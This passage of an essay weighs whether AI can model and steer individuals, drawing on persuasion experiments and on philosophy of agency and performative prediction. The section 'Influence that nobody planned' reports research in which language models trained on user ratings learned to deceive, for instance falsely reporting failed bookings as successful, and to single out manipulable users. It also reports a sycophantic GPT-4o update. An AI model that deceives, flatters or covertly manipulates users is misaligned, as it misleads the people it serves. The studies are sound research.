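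The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote about 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made more inaccurate claims.

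The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore has at most a small lasting effect. The experiments do not show the effect of repeated conversations, which are closer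 to how people use these systems.

These figures are also averages, like most of the successes in prediction. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moves 13 points, or that a quarter of people move 52 points and the rest do not move. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various human persuaders. That rate would be very valuable to a campaign that needs votes. It would be of limited use to someone who needs to persuade one particular opponent, because she would still be slightly more likely than not to remain unpersuaded.

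### How much comes from knowing the person

The argument about superintelligence concerns more detailed models of individuals, so it matters how much this persuasion depends on having such a model. The 2026 experiments did not compare an AI that had a profile of the participant with one that had none. The AI could tailor its replies to what participants wrote, but so could the humans.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 language models. Giving the models information about the person increased their persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training the models to persuade increased it by up to 51%, and instructing them to use a better strategy increased it by up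 to 27%. The best strategy was to provide a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

One reading of these results is that a persuader gains little from detailed knowledge of people, because most people respond to the same thing. The 2026 data give this some support, since the AI's advantage over humans was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, and it did not need a different approach for each.

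But the small effect of personalisation today may instead reflect how poor the models of individuals are, in which case we can infer little from it about the effect of using an exact model. If a language model given 500 answers about a person predicts her responses barely better than one given her age and politics, we should not expect tailoring messages with it to help much. Both readings fit the evidence. To decide between them, researchers would need a setting in which they could predict individual responses well, and then test whether using those predictions to choose messages made a large difference.

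### Influence that nobody planned

In the persuasion experiments, people told the AI what to argue for, but a system can also learn to influence its users without being told to, if its training rewards it for their approval. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models, in settings such as therapy-like chats and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, some claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, because users rated good news more highly.

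In a further test, only about 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else. This is a simple form of targeted influence, and it arose without a detailed profile of anyone. The experiment does not show how often real people would reward manipulation, or how easily a model could identify those who would.

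Training on approval has since gone wrong in at least one large real-world case. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Flattery is much milder than the deception in the simulations, but the cause was similar.

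People may also hand over their judgement willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The analysis looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. In some cases, Claude wrote complete messages to people in the user's life, which the user apparently sent word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

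The study measures the potential for harm in the text of conversations. It doesn't establish what users did afterwards, or whether they later thought their judgement had suffered. Even a very low rate could affect many people, however. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each had one conversation a week and one in ten thousand of those conversations went badly, 70,000 people would be affected each week.

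If Mara asked an AI whether to leave her job, accepted its answer without thinking and sent the letter it wrote for her, she would resemble these users. She would have given up much of her judgement, but nobody would have steered her, because nobody would have decided in advance that she should leave. An AI can influence her in this way without an accurate model of her, as long as she trusts it and it answers her question.

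### In what sense modelling and control are crude

In published research, predictions of what a particular person will do are crude. Companies may have better private models, built from records of behaviour instead of interviews. A more intelligent system would not necessarily predict people much better. Peng and colleagues report that the earlier version of the interview study had a relative score of 85% on the General Social Survey. With a much newer language model, the interviews alone now give 87%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the analysis has also changed. Park and colleagues found that they could randomly remove 80% of each interview and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy.

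These results suggest that much of the difficulty in predicting people comes from the limits of the data, or from the people themselves, who may have no settled answer to give. A superintelligence might find far more in the same transcript than current models do, and it could certainly gather better data. Nobody has measured how much either would improve its predictions.

AI now persuades strangers by text better than the best people researchers could find, so it is misleading to call its average effect "crude", although the word does describe its control over a chosen individual. An AI persuader can make someone like Mara more likely to support a policy or give a few pence to charity, but it cannot reliably make her do either, and most of the effect on her opinion will probably be gone within a year.

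The ability to predict people can improve without the ability to influence them, and vice versa. AI became more persuasive by giving people more information, faster, while knowing very little about them. Simulations of individuals improved somewhat without giving anyone a new way to change those individuals' minds.

The feed version requires predicting how one person would respond to each of many things she might read, and none of these studies measures that ability directly. It is hard to test because Mara can read only one list first, and nobody can observe what she would have done after reading a different one. Researchers can compare groups instead. They could give some people articles a model selected for them, give others articles it selected for somebody else, and see whether the matched group showed the model's target behaviour more often. The 2025 test of personalisation is the closest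 of these studies to such an experiment, and the benefit it found was small.

The premise that people can already be modelled and controlled, though imperfectly, therefore holds up well. The further premise that a superintelligence would differ from today's influencers only in precision looks weaker. It suggests that influence grows as models become more precise, from the advertiser's model to the exact model of Mara, but so far the largest gains in influence have not come from greater precision.

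## Whether a fully predictable being still has goals

Today's forecasts of individuals are poor, but the argument about superintelligence concerns near-perfect ones. In the purest case, a system predicts with certainty that Mara will resign and doesn't act on the prediction. Suppose it does this by tracking the particles in her body and her office, applying the laws of physics, and calculating where the ink will land on her letter. If it can do all this without referring to her wish for free evenings, talk of that wish may seem to be only a convenience for people who can't do the calculation.

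### Nozick's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tries to answer an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians who find people as simple as good engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as swarms of particles rather than brokers and bids, and they can work out days in advance which ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to suppose that a broker wants anything. Perhaps, then, people have beliefs and goals only from the point of view of observers as limited as themselves.

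Dennett begins his answer with three strategies for predicting things, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses a thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it is designed to do. For example, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium.

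Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expect it to act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. For example, a friend might know that Mara values her evenings and that her firm has just extended its hours. Without knowing any neuroscience, the friend can predict that she will resign.

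Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great volume really does have beliefs and desires. This doesn't concede Nozick's point, even though the Martians don't use the strategy. Dennett says that predictors choose whether to use it, but that their choice doesn't affect whether it would succeed. The strategy would work on Mara even if every predictor in the universe preferred physics.

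He then describes what a Martian who ignored beliefs and desires would miss. The Martian watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicts every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see this does not understand the market. Similarly, Mara could resign by letter, by email or in person, in any words she liked. These events have very little in common physically, but after any of them her manager would start looking for a replacement.

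Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that someone she calls "dear" will be home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracking a vast number of physical events, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away, and the human's success looks like magic to it.

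Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs. The Martian could avoid this by using physics alone to calculate what the human will write down. But he would then be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

Dennett (1994) argues in *Get Real* that beings who could predict every single case might still notice a simple regularity in their predictions and be unable to explain it. For example, Martians who had forecast thousands of resignations would see that a desk soon empties after certain letters, emails and conversations. They could predict each empty desk, but to explain what those messages have in common, they would have to say that each one tells a manager that somebody intends to leave.

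### What makes a pattern real

This reply to Nozick relies on there being an objective pattern in what people do. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains the idea with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Sending someone the picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but sending the rule takes far fewer. If nine of the dots are wrong, the sender can add a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the exceptions take 90 bits, and the whole message is still far shorter than 900. If a random half of the dots are wrong, the rule plus its exceptions is no shorter than a list of every dot, and no pattern is left.

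Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This helps answer Nozick because a shorter description can exist even if nobody needs it. The Martians can list every particle on Wall Street, but a description in terms of brokers and orders is still much shorter. Giving a picture a short name does not create a pattern, because a general system would need a different name for every possible picture of 900 dots, which would require names of up to 900 bits.

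Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. The whole grid is visible and the rule involves no chance, so anyone who applies it can predict the next step with certainty. Yet larger patterns appear, such as the glider, a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

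Mathematicians have proved that gliders and similar shapes in Conway's Game of Life could make up a working computer, which could then run a chess program on a grid of perhaps ten trillion cells. Dennett points out that one could predict the program's moves either by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps or by asking which move is best for White. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly and stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

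This is very close to Mara's situation in the forecast version. The chess program runs in a fully deterministic world that an observer can predict perfectly from its smallest parts, and that world still contains a pattern of aims and moves. Someone who doubts that a chess program has goals can reject it as an example of agency, but they would need a reason other than predictability, because the pattern exists even if an observer can calculate every cell perfectly.

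### Lecterns, thermostats and rival interpretations

A common objection to the intentional stance is that too many things would count as agents. Dennett considers a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. He replies that describing the lectern this way gives us no predictive power we did not already have.

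That reply is awkward, because the intentional stance does not help the Martians predict people either. Dennett's later account of patterns provides a better one. "It stays where it is" describes the lectern, and adding beliefs only makes the description longer. No comparably short physical description covers what Mara does at work, at home and on the telephone. In reply to the philosopher Mark Richard, Dennett adds that one successful prediction shows little. The stance works on people because the single assumption that they are roughly rational yields indefinitely many predictions, most of which do far better than chance.

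The thermostat is a harder case, because Dennett accepts that it has beliefs of a minimal kind. It registers that something is too high or too low and responds. But the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat in particular. If engineers gave it a way to see people shiver, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would be more definitely about the room's temperature. Dennett finds no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real belief begins. Many people will think this too generous, but Mara would also meet a much stricter standard that excluded thermostats.

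The worry that agency depends on the observer is more serious, and Dennett partly concedes it. He imagines two people who attribute different sets of beliefs and desires to the same woman. Each predicts her well over many years, with some errors. They may disagree even about momentous decisions, and each may be right about as often as the other. Dennett thinks no deeper fact would then determine which set of beliefs is really hers.

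If one friend thinks Mara wants her evenings back and another thinks she wants to get away from her manager, there may be no fact about who is right. On Dennett's view, it can be objectively true that Mara has goals even if there is no objective fact about what they are. That is enough to answer Nozick, but it would be a problem for anyone asking whether a particular goal is her own, since that question assumes she definitely has it.

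### Goals as causes inside the person

Some philosophers think goals are more than patterns in behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", and that people use everyday psychology to detect their effects through a lot of noise. List takes a more moderate position. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, but not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

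On both views, a forecast leaves Mara's goals in place because it changes nothing inside her. If her wish for free evenings is a brain state that helps cause her resignation, then a calculation from particles has to include the particles that make up that state to get the right answer, whether or not the system has a name for it.

Such a calculation would not replace an explanation by goals either. On List's account of causal control, Mara's intention makes the difference to whether she resigns, while the exact state of her brain is too fine-grained to do so. Dennett makes a similar point about a restaurant with a sign reading "Free Lunch". Knowing whether people in New York or Tokyo can read the sign is more useful for predicting how many it will attract than knowing its colour or lettering. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a real cause.

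The two views disagree about a machine that behaves like a person but works differently inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that looks up all its replies in a gigantic table. A realist can deny that this machine believes anything. Dennett answers that, in our world, some intelligent agent must have worked out the replies beforehand, even if that agent is not in the machine. A person who reasons and a machine that consults a table could both be perfectly predictable, so perfect prediction does not help decide which kind of thing Mara is.

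On Paul Churchland's view, a fully predictable person might have no goals at all. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than everyday psychology that people will give up talk of beliefs and desires. A perfect forecast from brain activity would prove him right only if the theory behind it were also manageable and contained nothing that corresponds to goals. Dennett accepts that a description of every neuron would predict behaviour more accurately, but he thinks it would be too cumbersome to replace the intentional stance.

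### A test based on adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal test for agency that does not depend on how useful it is to interpret a system as an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions affected the world differently.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse that can go left or right across some ice. It slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that heads left finds it 30% of the time. If the experimenters change the probability of cheese on the right to 10%, these figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts to head left is adapting to the consequences of its actions. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does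 not adapt if someone widens the pipe.

The test can also identify the agent's goal. If the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

The test does not depend on the agent being unpredictable. The proof that the method works assumes that agents always choose the best available rule and break ties in a fixed order, so anyone who knows such an agent's aims and situation can work out which rule it will adopt. The test does require the agent to know about the change. If the cheese moves and the mouse has no way to find out, its failure to adapt is not evidence that it lacks goals.

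To apply the test to Mara, suppose that her firm abolishes evening work while every other employer introduces it, and she knows that she would lose her free evenings if she left. In the forecast version she stays, as an accurate system would have predicted. She also stays in the message version. The influencer may have changed what she believes about other jobs or how much she minds her own, but she still adapts to what she believes the consequences of leaving would be, so she is an agent in both versions.

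The feed version is more complicated. Kenton and colleagues test for adaptation by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. If the reading list stays the same and Mara learns about the new hours, she stays in her job, so she passes. But the real system would change the list, searching for one that made her resign despite the new hours or one that kept the news from her. If it always succeeded, she would resign however bad resigning was for her, and only the list would change. The system would then pass the test too, as an agent whose goal is for her to resign.

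Kenton and colleagues find a similar structure in a proposed recommendation system. Its designers hoped to remove any incentive to shift users' opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. But if the model were built from data on past users, a change in how people react to content would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. In that case, the system would be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way. In the feed version, then, two agents are behind the resignation by this test, but the test does not determine whose goal the resignation serves.

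In the alteration version, whether Mara is still an agent depends on what the alteration did. If it gave her a desire to leave for its own sake, she would no longer care about the new hours, but she would still adapt how she left, for example by filling in a form if the firm required one instead of a letter. If the alteration instead made her hand sign any paper put in front of her, she would sign even a contract that kept her in the job, and the signing would fail the test. Acting directly on a brain can therefore leave someone an agent or stop her from being one, at least for that act.

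Kenton and colleagues also allow us to consider a system together with the process that created it. They count a thermostat as an agent only when the process of designing it is included, because the thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. We could treat Mara and whoever altered her as one system in the same way, because he would have given her another desire if her leaving had not suited him. But unlike the thermostat, the altered Mara also adapts by herself.

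A rival formal approach, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), ignores how a system came about. It looks for a consistent way to read a machine's internal states as the beliefs of something solving a POMDP, a standard mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. It would therefore classify the altered Mara the same way as a woman who had always had that brain. One drawback is that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as acting.

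### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can show that something is an agent without relying on prior choices. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires first making a choice, which they regard as arbitrary, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

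Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. The boundary of a person who explores a room with a stick could include or exclude the stick. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having 20 degrees as its goal, unless we add a rule about which goals are meaningful.

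The condition about adaptation is the most relevant to predictability. If any change in behaviour counts, Mara adapts whenever her circumstances change. On a stricter definition, something adapts only if it changes the rule that links its circumstances to its behaviour. An exact model of Mara's response pattern could be read as one fixed rule, in which case she never adapts in this stricter sense. But any deterministic system can be described this way, including one that forecasts her. The description fitted Mara equally well before anyone modelled her, so it gives no reason to think that she lost anything by being modelled.

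*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that treating agency as frame-dependent makes it a property of a perspective rather than of the system. It proposes examining how a system processes information, and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of processing.

The objection does not succeed as it stands, because something can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A train passenger has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but once we choose the ground, there is a correct answer. The claim by Abel and colleagues that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to defend. They present their argument as purely philosophical, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose between frames. One option they mention is to choose the frame with the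 most predictive or explanatory power. Nozick's Martians show that a frame can be unnecessary for prediction but necessary for explanation. The Martians can predict everything without a frame in which Mara is an agent, but they cannot explain why such different messages all lead to empty desks.

### What people think about perfect prediction

Several scientists have argued that free will is an illusion because brain activity can reveal what people will do before they are aware of having decided. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether perfect prediction conflicts with the ordinary idea of free will. Participants read stories in which neuroscientists could use earlier brain activity to predict a person's every decision with 100% accuracy. Most participants thought the person still had free will, except when the story also raised the concern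 that someone could manipulate the person's behaviour.

Eddy Nahmias and Morgan Thompson obtained a similar result with a new study in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* (2014). They adapted their scenario from the writer Sam Harris, who had predicted that most people would find it incompatible with free will. In their version, a lightweight cap scans all of the wearer's brain activity, so neuroscientists know what she will think, decide and do before she is aware of deciding. Most participants saw no conflict with free will. This supports the earlier finding but is not an independent replication, since Nahmias worked on both. The chapter is one side of a debate with Joshua Knobe, who disagrees about what ordinary people believe.

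Nahmias and Thompson think most people are "theory-lite", meaning that they have no detailed theory of what minds are or how free will works. If so, learning that decisions have causes in the brain would contradict little of what they believe. In a Scientific American article, Nahmias (2015) describes lying awake one night considering different ways to begin it. The activity of his neurons explains why he thought of those openings and why he wrote the words he did. A scanner that predicted his choice from that activity would have been detecting his deliberation.

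These experiments show how people use the idea of free will, but they don't prove that people are right to use it that way. They also covered more than agency, though someone who thinks the wearer of the cap decides freely presumably also thinks she has goals. The effect of manipulation suggests that people who find perfect prediction disturbing may be imagining what somebody could do with it. That fits the contrast between the forecast and the alteration, but it doesn't settle the case of the feed, because people may disagree about whether a well-chosen reading list is manipulation.

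The neuroscientists could tell the wearer of the cap what she is about to do, rather than silently predicting it or manipulating her. She could then try to do the opposite.

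## Whether a real agent must be able to defy a prediction

Many people would say that a real agent must be able to do the opposite of what is predicted. On this view, an agent could always prove a predictor wrong, and anything that could not is only doing what its causes make it do. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) imagines that someone who claims to know the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe tells you what you are about to do, and you make it your rule to do something else. She expects most people to say that they could adopt this rule and that nothing would stop them from following it.

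### Secret and announced predictions

You can't use the rule against a prediction you never hear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani with distinguishing private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. The forecast in Mara's story is private, like the predictions of Nozick's Martians. If the system seals a card reading "leave" in an envelope and opens it after she has resigned, the prediction is correct, no matter how good she is at defying forecasts she hears.

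Now suppose the system has to show Mara the card first, and she always does the opposite of what she reads. Whether the card reads "leave" or "stay", the forecast will be wrong. But a second observer who doesn't tell her his forecast can still predict what she'll do. If he knows that the system writes "leave" whenever it can't find a correct answer, he can write "stay" in his notebook and be right.

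Rummens and Cuypers (2009) express this in equations in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let P be the forecast and A the action. A correct forecast requires P = A, but a contrarian makes A = not-P, so a correct forecast would require P = not-P, which has no solution. More information would not help. The system may predict as well as the silent observer that Mara will stay, but putting that on the card would make it false.

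### Contrarian choosers and the book of life

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the contrarian chooser in 1965 to argue that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. In his version, the chooser has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so she can work out the forecast without being shown it, and then defy it. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a wrong prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what follows from the information with what the predictor can deduce from it. The facts may settle that the chooser will stay, even though she would leave if the predictor deduced this, because she would deduce it too.

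Some of Scriven's critics thought the outcome depended on whether Mara or the predictor calculated faster, since a quick enough predictor could revise its forecast after she had run out of time to react. But a system that waits until she can no longer change course is hardly forecasting, so Rummens and Cuypers require its forecast to be final at a definite time before she acts.

In 1960, the brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that you are not obliged to accept any forecast of your choice before you make it. Suppose a scientist examines Mara's brain and calculates that she will leave. If she came to believe this, her brain would change, and the forecast would no longer be based on its current state. The scientist can therefore be right to believe the forecast even though Mara has no obligation to accept it. MacKay inferred that her choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes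 it.

According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay reached this result by counting a forecast as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard and believed it. That is too strict. If "leave" is written on the sealed card and Mara leaves, the forecast was true, even if she would have stayed after reading it. But MacKay seems right about Mara's own position. She can't treat her resignation as settled, the way she treats tomorrow's sunrise, because accepting the forecast may affect whether she resigns.

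Alvin Goldman argued in 1968 that in some deterministic worlds, a person could read, without falsifying it, a "book of life" that correctly predicts her whole life. For example, Mara might read that she will resign on Friday, reconsider, find that she still wants to leave, and resign that day. Rummens and Cuypers accept that this is possible but call it a "quirky exception", because the book would be wrong if reading any passage led her to act differently. But Goldman only has to show that one such reader is possible, and that reader can deliberate as carefully as anyone else.

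### A box with two lights

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a much simpler device that defies predictions. A box has a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A beginner could program it, and it would work in a deterministic world. This is puzzling, because a machine with full information about the past and the laws of such a world should apparently be able to predict everything, including what the box does.

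Ismael answers that determinism does not guarantee that any machine inside the universe could know enough to predict what will happen. In Newton's physics, however many past events the machine has recorded, one more event elsewhere could change what happens next. Only the complete list of events fixes the future, and nobody inside the universe can know that a list is complete. In relativity, what happens to the box tomorrow can depend on signals from places so distant that nobody near the box could have heard from them today. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects this reasoning and argues that the paradox reveals nothing about determinism. Whoever is right about physics, a deterministic box can still defy any forecast that someone enters into it.

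Ismael also explains why our own choices feel open to us. Suppose we ask a machine, "What answer is about to appear on your screen?" Whatever it displays will be correct, so no evidence limits what it can display. A decision resembles this kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Mara may fail to do what she decides, but she can't be wrong that she has decided it, so she doesn't need to consult a forecast first.

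A system can tell a contrarian something true if it describes how she responds to predictions instead of predicting her next act. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. A forecast of many cases may lead to precautions that prevent them, but "many cases without precautions, few with them" can be correct whether or not people take precautions. Similarly, a system could truthfully tell the contrarian Mara that she will stay if told she will leave, and leave if told she will stay.

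### Forecasts that come true when announced

Few people resist predictions as strongly as the box does. Suppose Mara only partly resists them, so that if she hears that her probability of leaving is p, it becomes 0.8 − 0.5p.

| Probability the system announces | Mara's probability of leaving after she hears it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

The forecast comes true when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.8, or p = 0.533. This value is called a fixed point. One resignation can't confirm a probability, but if the system announced 53.3% to 1,000 people who responded as Mara does, about 533 of them would leave. The system could find the number by trial and error on its model of Mara, so the real Mara would need to see only the final number. A forecast of 0.8 produces 0.4, which produces 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.55, and each step halves the distance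 to the fixed point.

Election forecasts can draw voters toward the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a forecast that was still right after voters had reacted to it. In 1954 he proved that such a forecast, called a fixed point, exists under quite general conditions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain his proof with a drawing of a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the two match. A curve shows the outcome of each forecast. It can't start below the diagonal at the left edge or end above it at the right edge, so a curve with no breaks must touch the diagonal somewhere. Mara's line starts at 0.8 on the left, ends at 0.3 on the right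 and crosses the diagonal at 0.533.

The proof requires the response to be continuous, so it can't jump when the forecast changes gradually. That is roughly true of a large electorate, because a forecast of 52% instead of 51% will sway only some of the voters. It may not be true of one stubborn person. Suppose Mara is certain to leave if she hears that her probability of leaving is 50% or less, and certain to stay if she hears anything higher. Her curve jumps from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal, so any probability the system announces to her will be wrong.

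Machine learning researchers now study these problems under the name "performative prediction", which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as prediction that can change the reality it is about. Simon proved that a fixed point exists but did not show how to find one efficiently. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method that works even when responses change abruptly, provided the forecaster may choose between forecasts at random.

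This achieves less than it seems to. Suppose the system announces a 49.9% chance of leaving to half of a group of people as stubborn as Mara, and a 50.1% chance to the other half. The first half all leave and the second half all stay. The average forecast was 50% and half the people left, so the forecasts look accurate overall despite being badly wrong about each person. Perdomo himself warns that forecasts can pass demanding checks of this kind while explaining none of the variation in what people do.

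*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecaster trying to get the best accuracy score will almost never announce the fixed point, even when one exists. Suppose, in Mara's case, that leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, and that the system's penalty is the square of the difference between its forecast and the result. Under her formula, its best announcement is 0.525, which makes her probability of leaving 0.5375. The forecast is slightly off, but announcing it makes her slightly easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it. An announced forecast can therefore be a way of influencing someone even if the forecaster's only aim is a good score.

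Other people move toward a forecast instead of away from it. In a formula from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the new probability is a weighted average of the forecast and the original probability. If Mara's original probability is 0.8 and she moves halfway to the forecast, a forecast of 0.6 brings her to 0.7, and only a forecast of 0.8 is accurate. If she moves all the way, every forecast is accurate, so the forecaster can choose her probability.

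### A proof of what Mara will do

The LessWrong post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* considers a superintelligence that shows someone a formal proof of what she is going to do, which she can check step by step. The author argues that she can ignore the proof and do something else. If she would do that, she can never be shown a valid proof of this kind. The author compares this to the "chicken rule", which makes an artificial agent act against any early proof about its own choice, so that it can't learn that choice too soon.

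A commenter replied that a superintelligence would search for a proof P such that, after reading P, she does what P proves she will do. This is Simon's problem with proofs in place of percentages, and the answer again depends on how she responds.

If Mara would do the opposite of what every proof predicts, regardless of its wording or the circumstances, the post's author is right, because there is no suitable proof for even a superintelligence to find. But if there is even one proof that she would read and then act in line with, the commenter is right, and a superintelligence may well find it.

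Real people probably leave a lot of room for such a search. Another commenter pointed out that the proof is only one of many inputs that affect what a person does. A proof that fails on most days might work when Mara is tired or has just quarrelled with her manager. A superintelligence that could also arrange those conditions might make the proof look irresistible, although much of the effect would come from the conditions.

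A proof that works need not be a defeat for her, either. If one of its steps reveals that her firm is about to cut her pay, and she leaves for that reason, she has learned something relevant and acted on it. The post's author is worried about a different person, whose reason for leaving is the proof's conclusion that she will leave. The author thinks that this is "no way to live".

The author also treats the ability to resist a proof as a central example of a superintelligence being unable to determine someone's decisions. That claims too much, because although the superintelligence can't announce a true prediction to the contrarian Mara, it can make her leave by telling her that she will stay.

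### Defiance as a test of agency

Ismael's box defies every prediction it receives, but it has no goal. It would still flash red whenever someone predicted green, even if flashing red started a fire, so it also fails the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. Being able to defy announced predictions is therefore not enough to make something an agent.

A real agent need not be able to defy a prediction. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone predicting that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. If you see no good reason not to, you help, and it would be strange to say that the correct prediction had made you less free. Someone who thinks agency requires the ability to defy predictions could reply that you were still able to refuse, but some agents lack that ability. A father who hears a prediction that he will feed his baby tonight may be incapable of letting the child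 go hungry to prove it wrong, and he is still acting for the child's sake.

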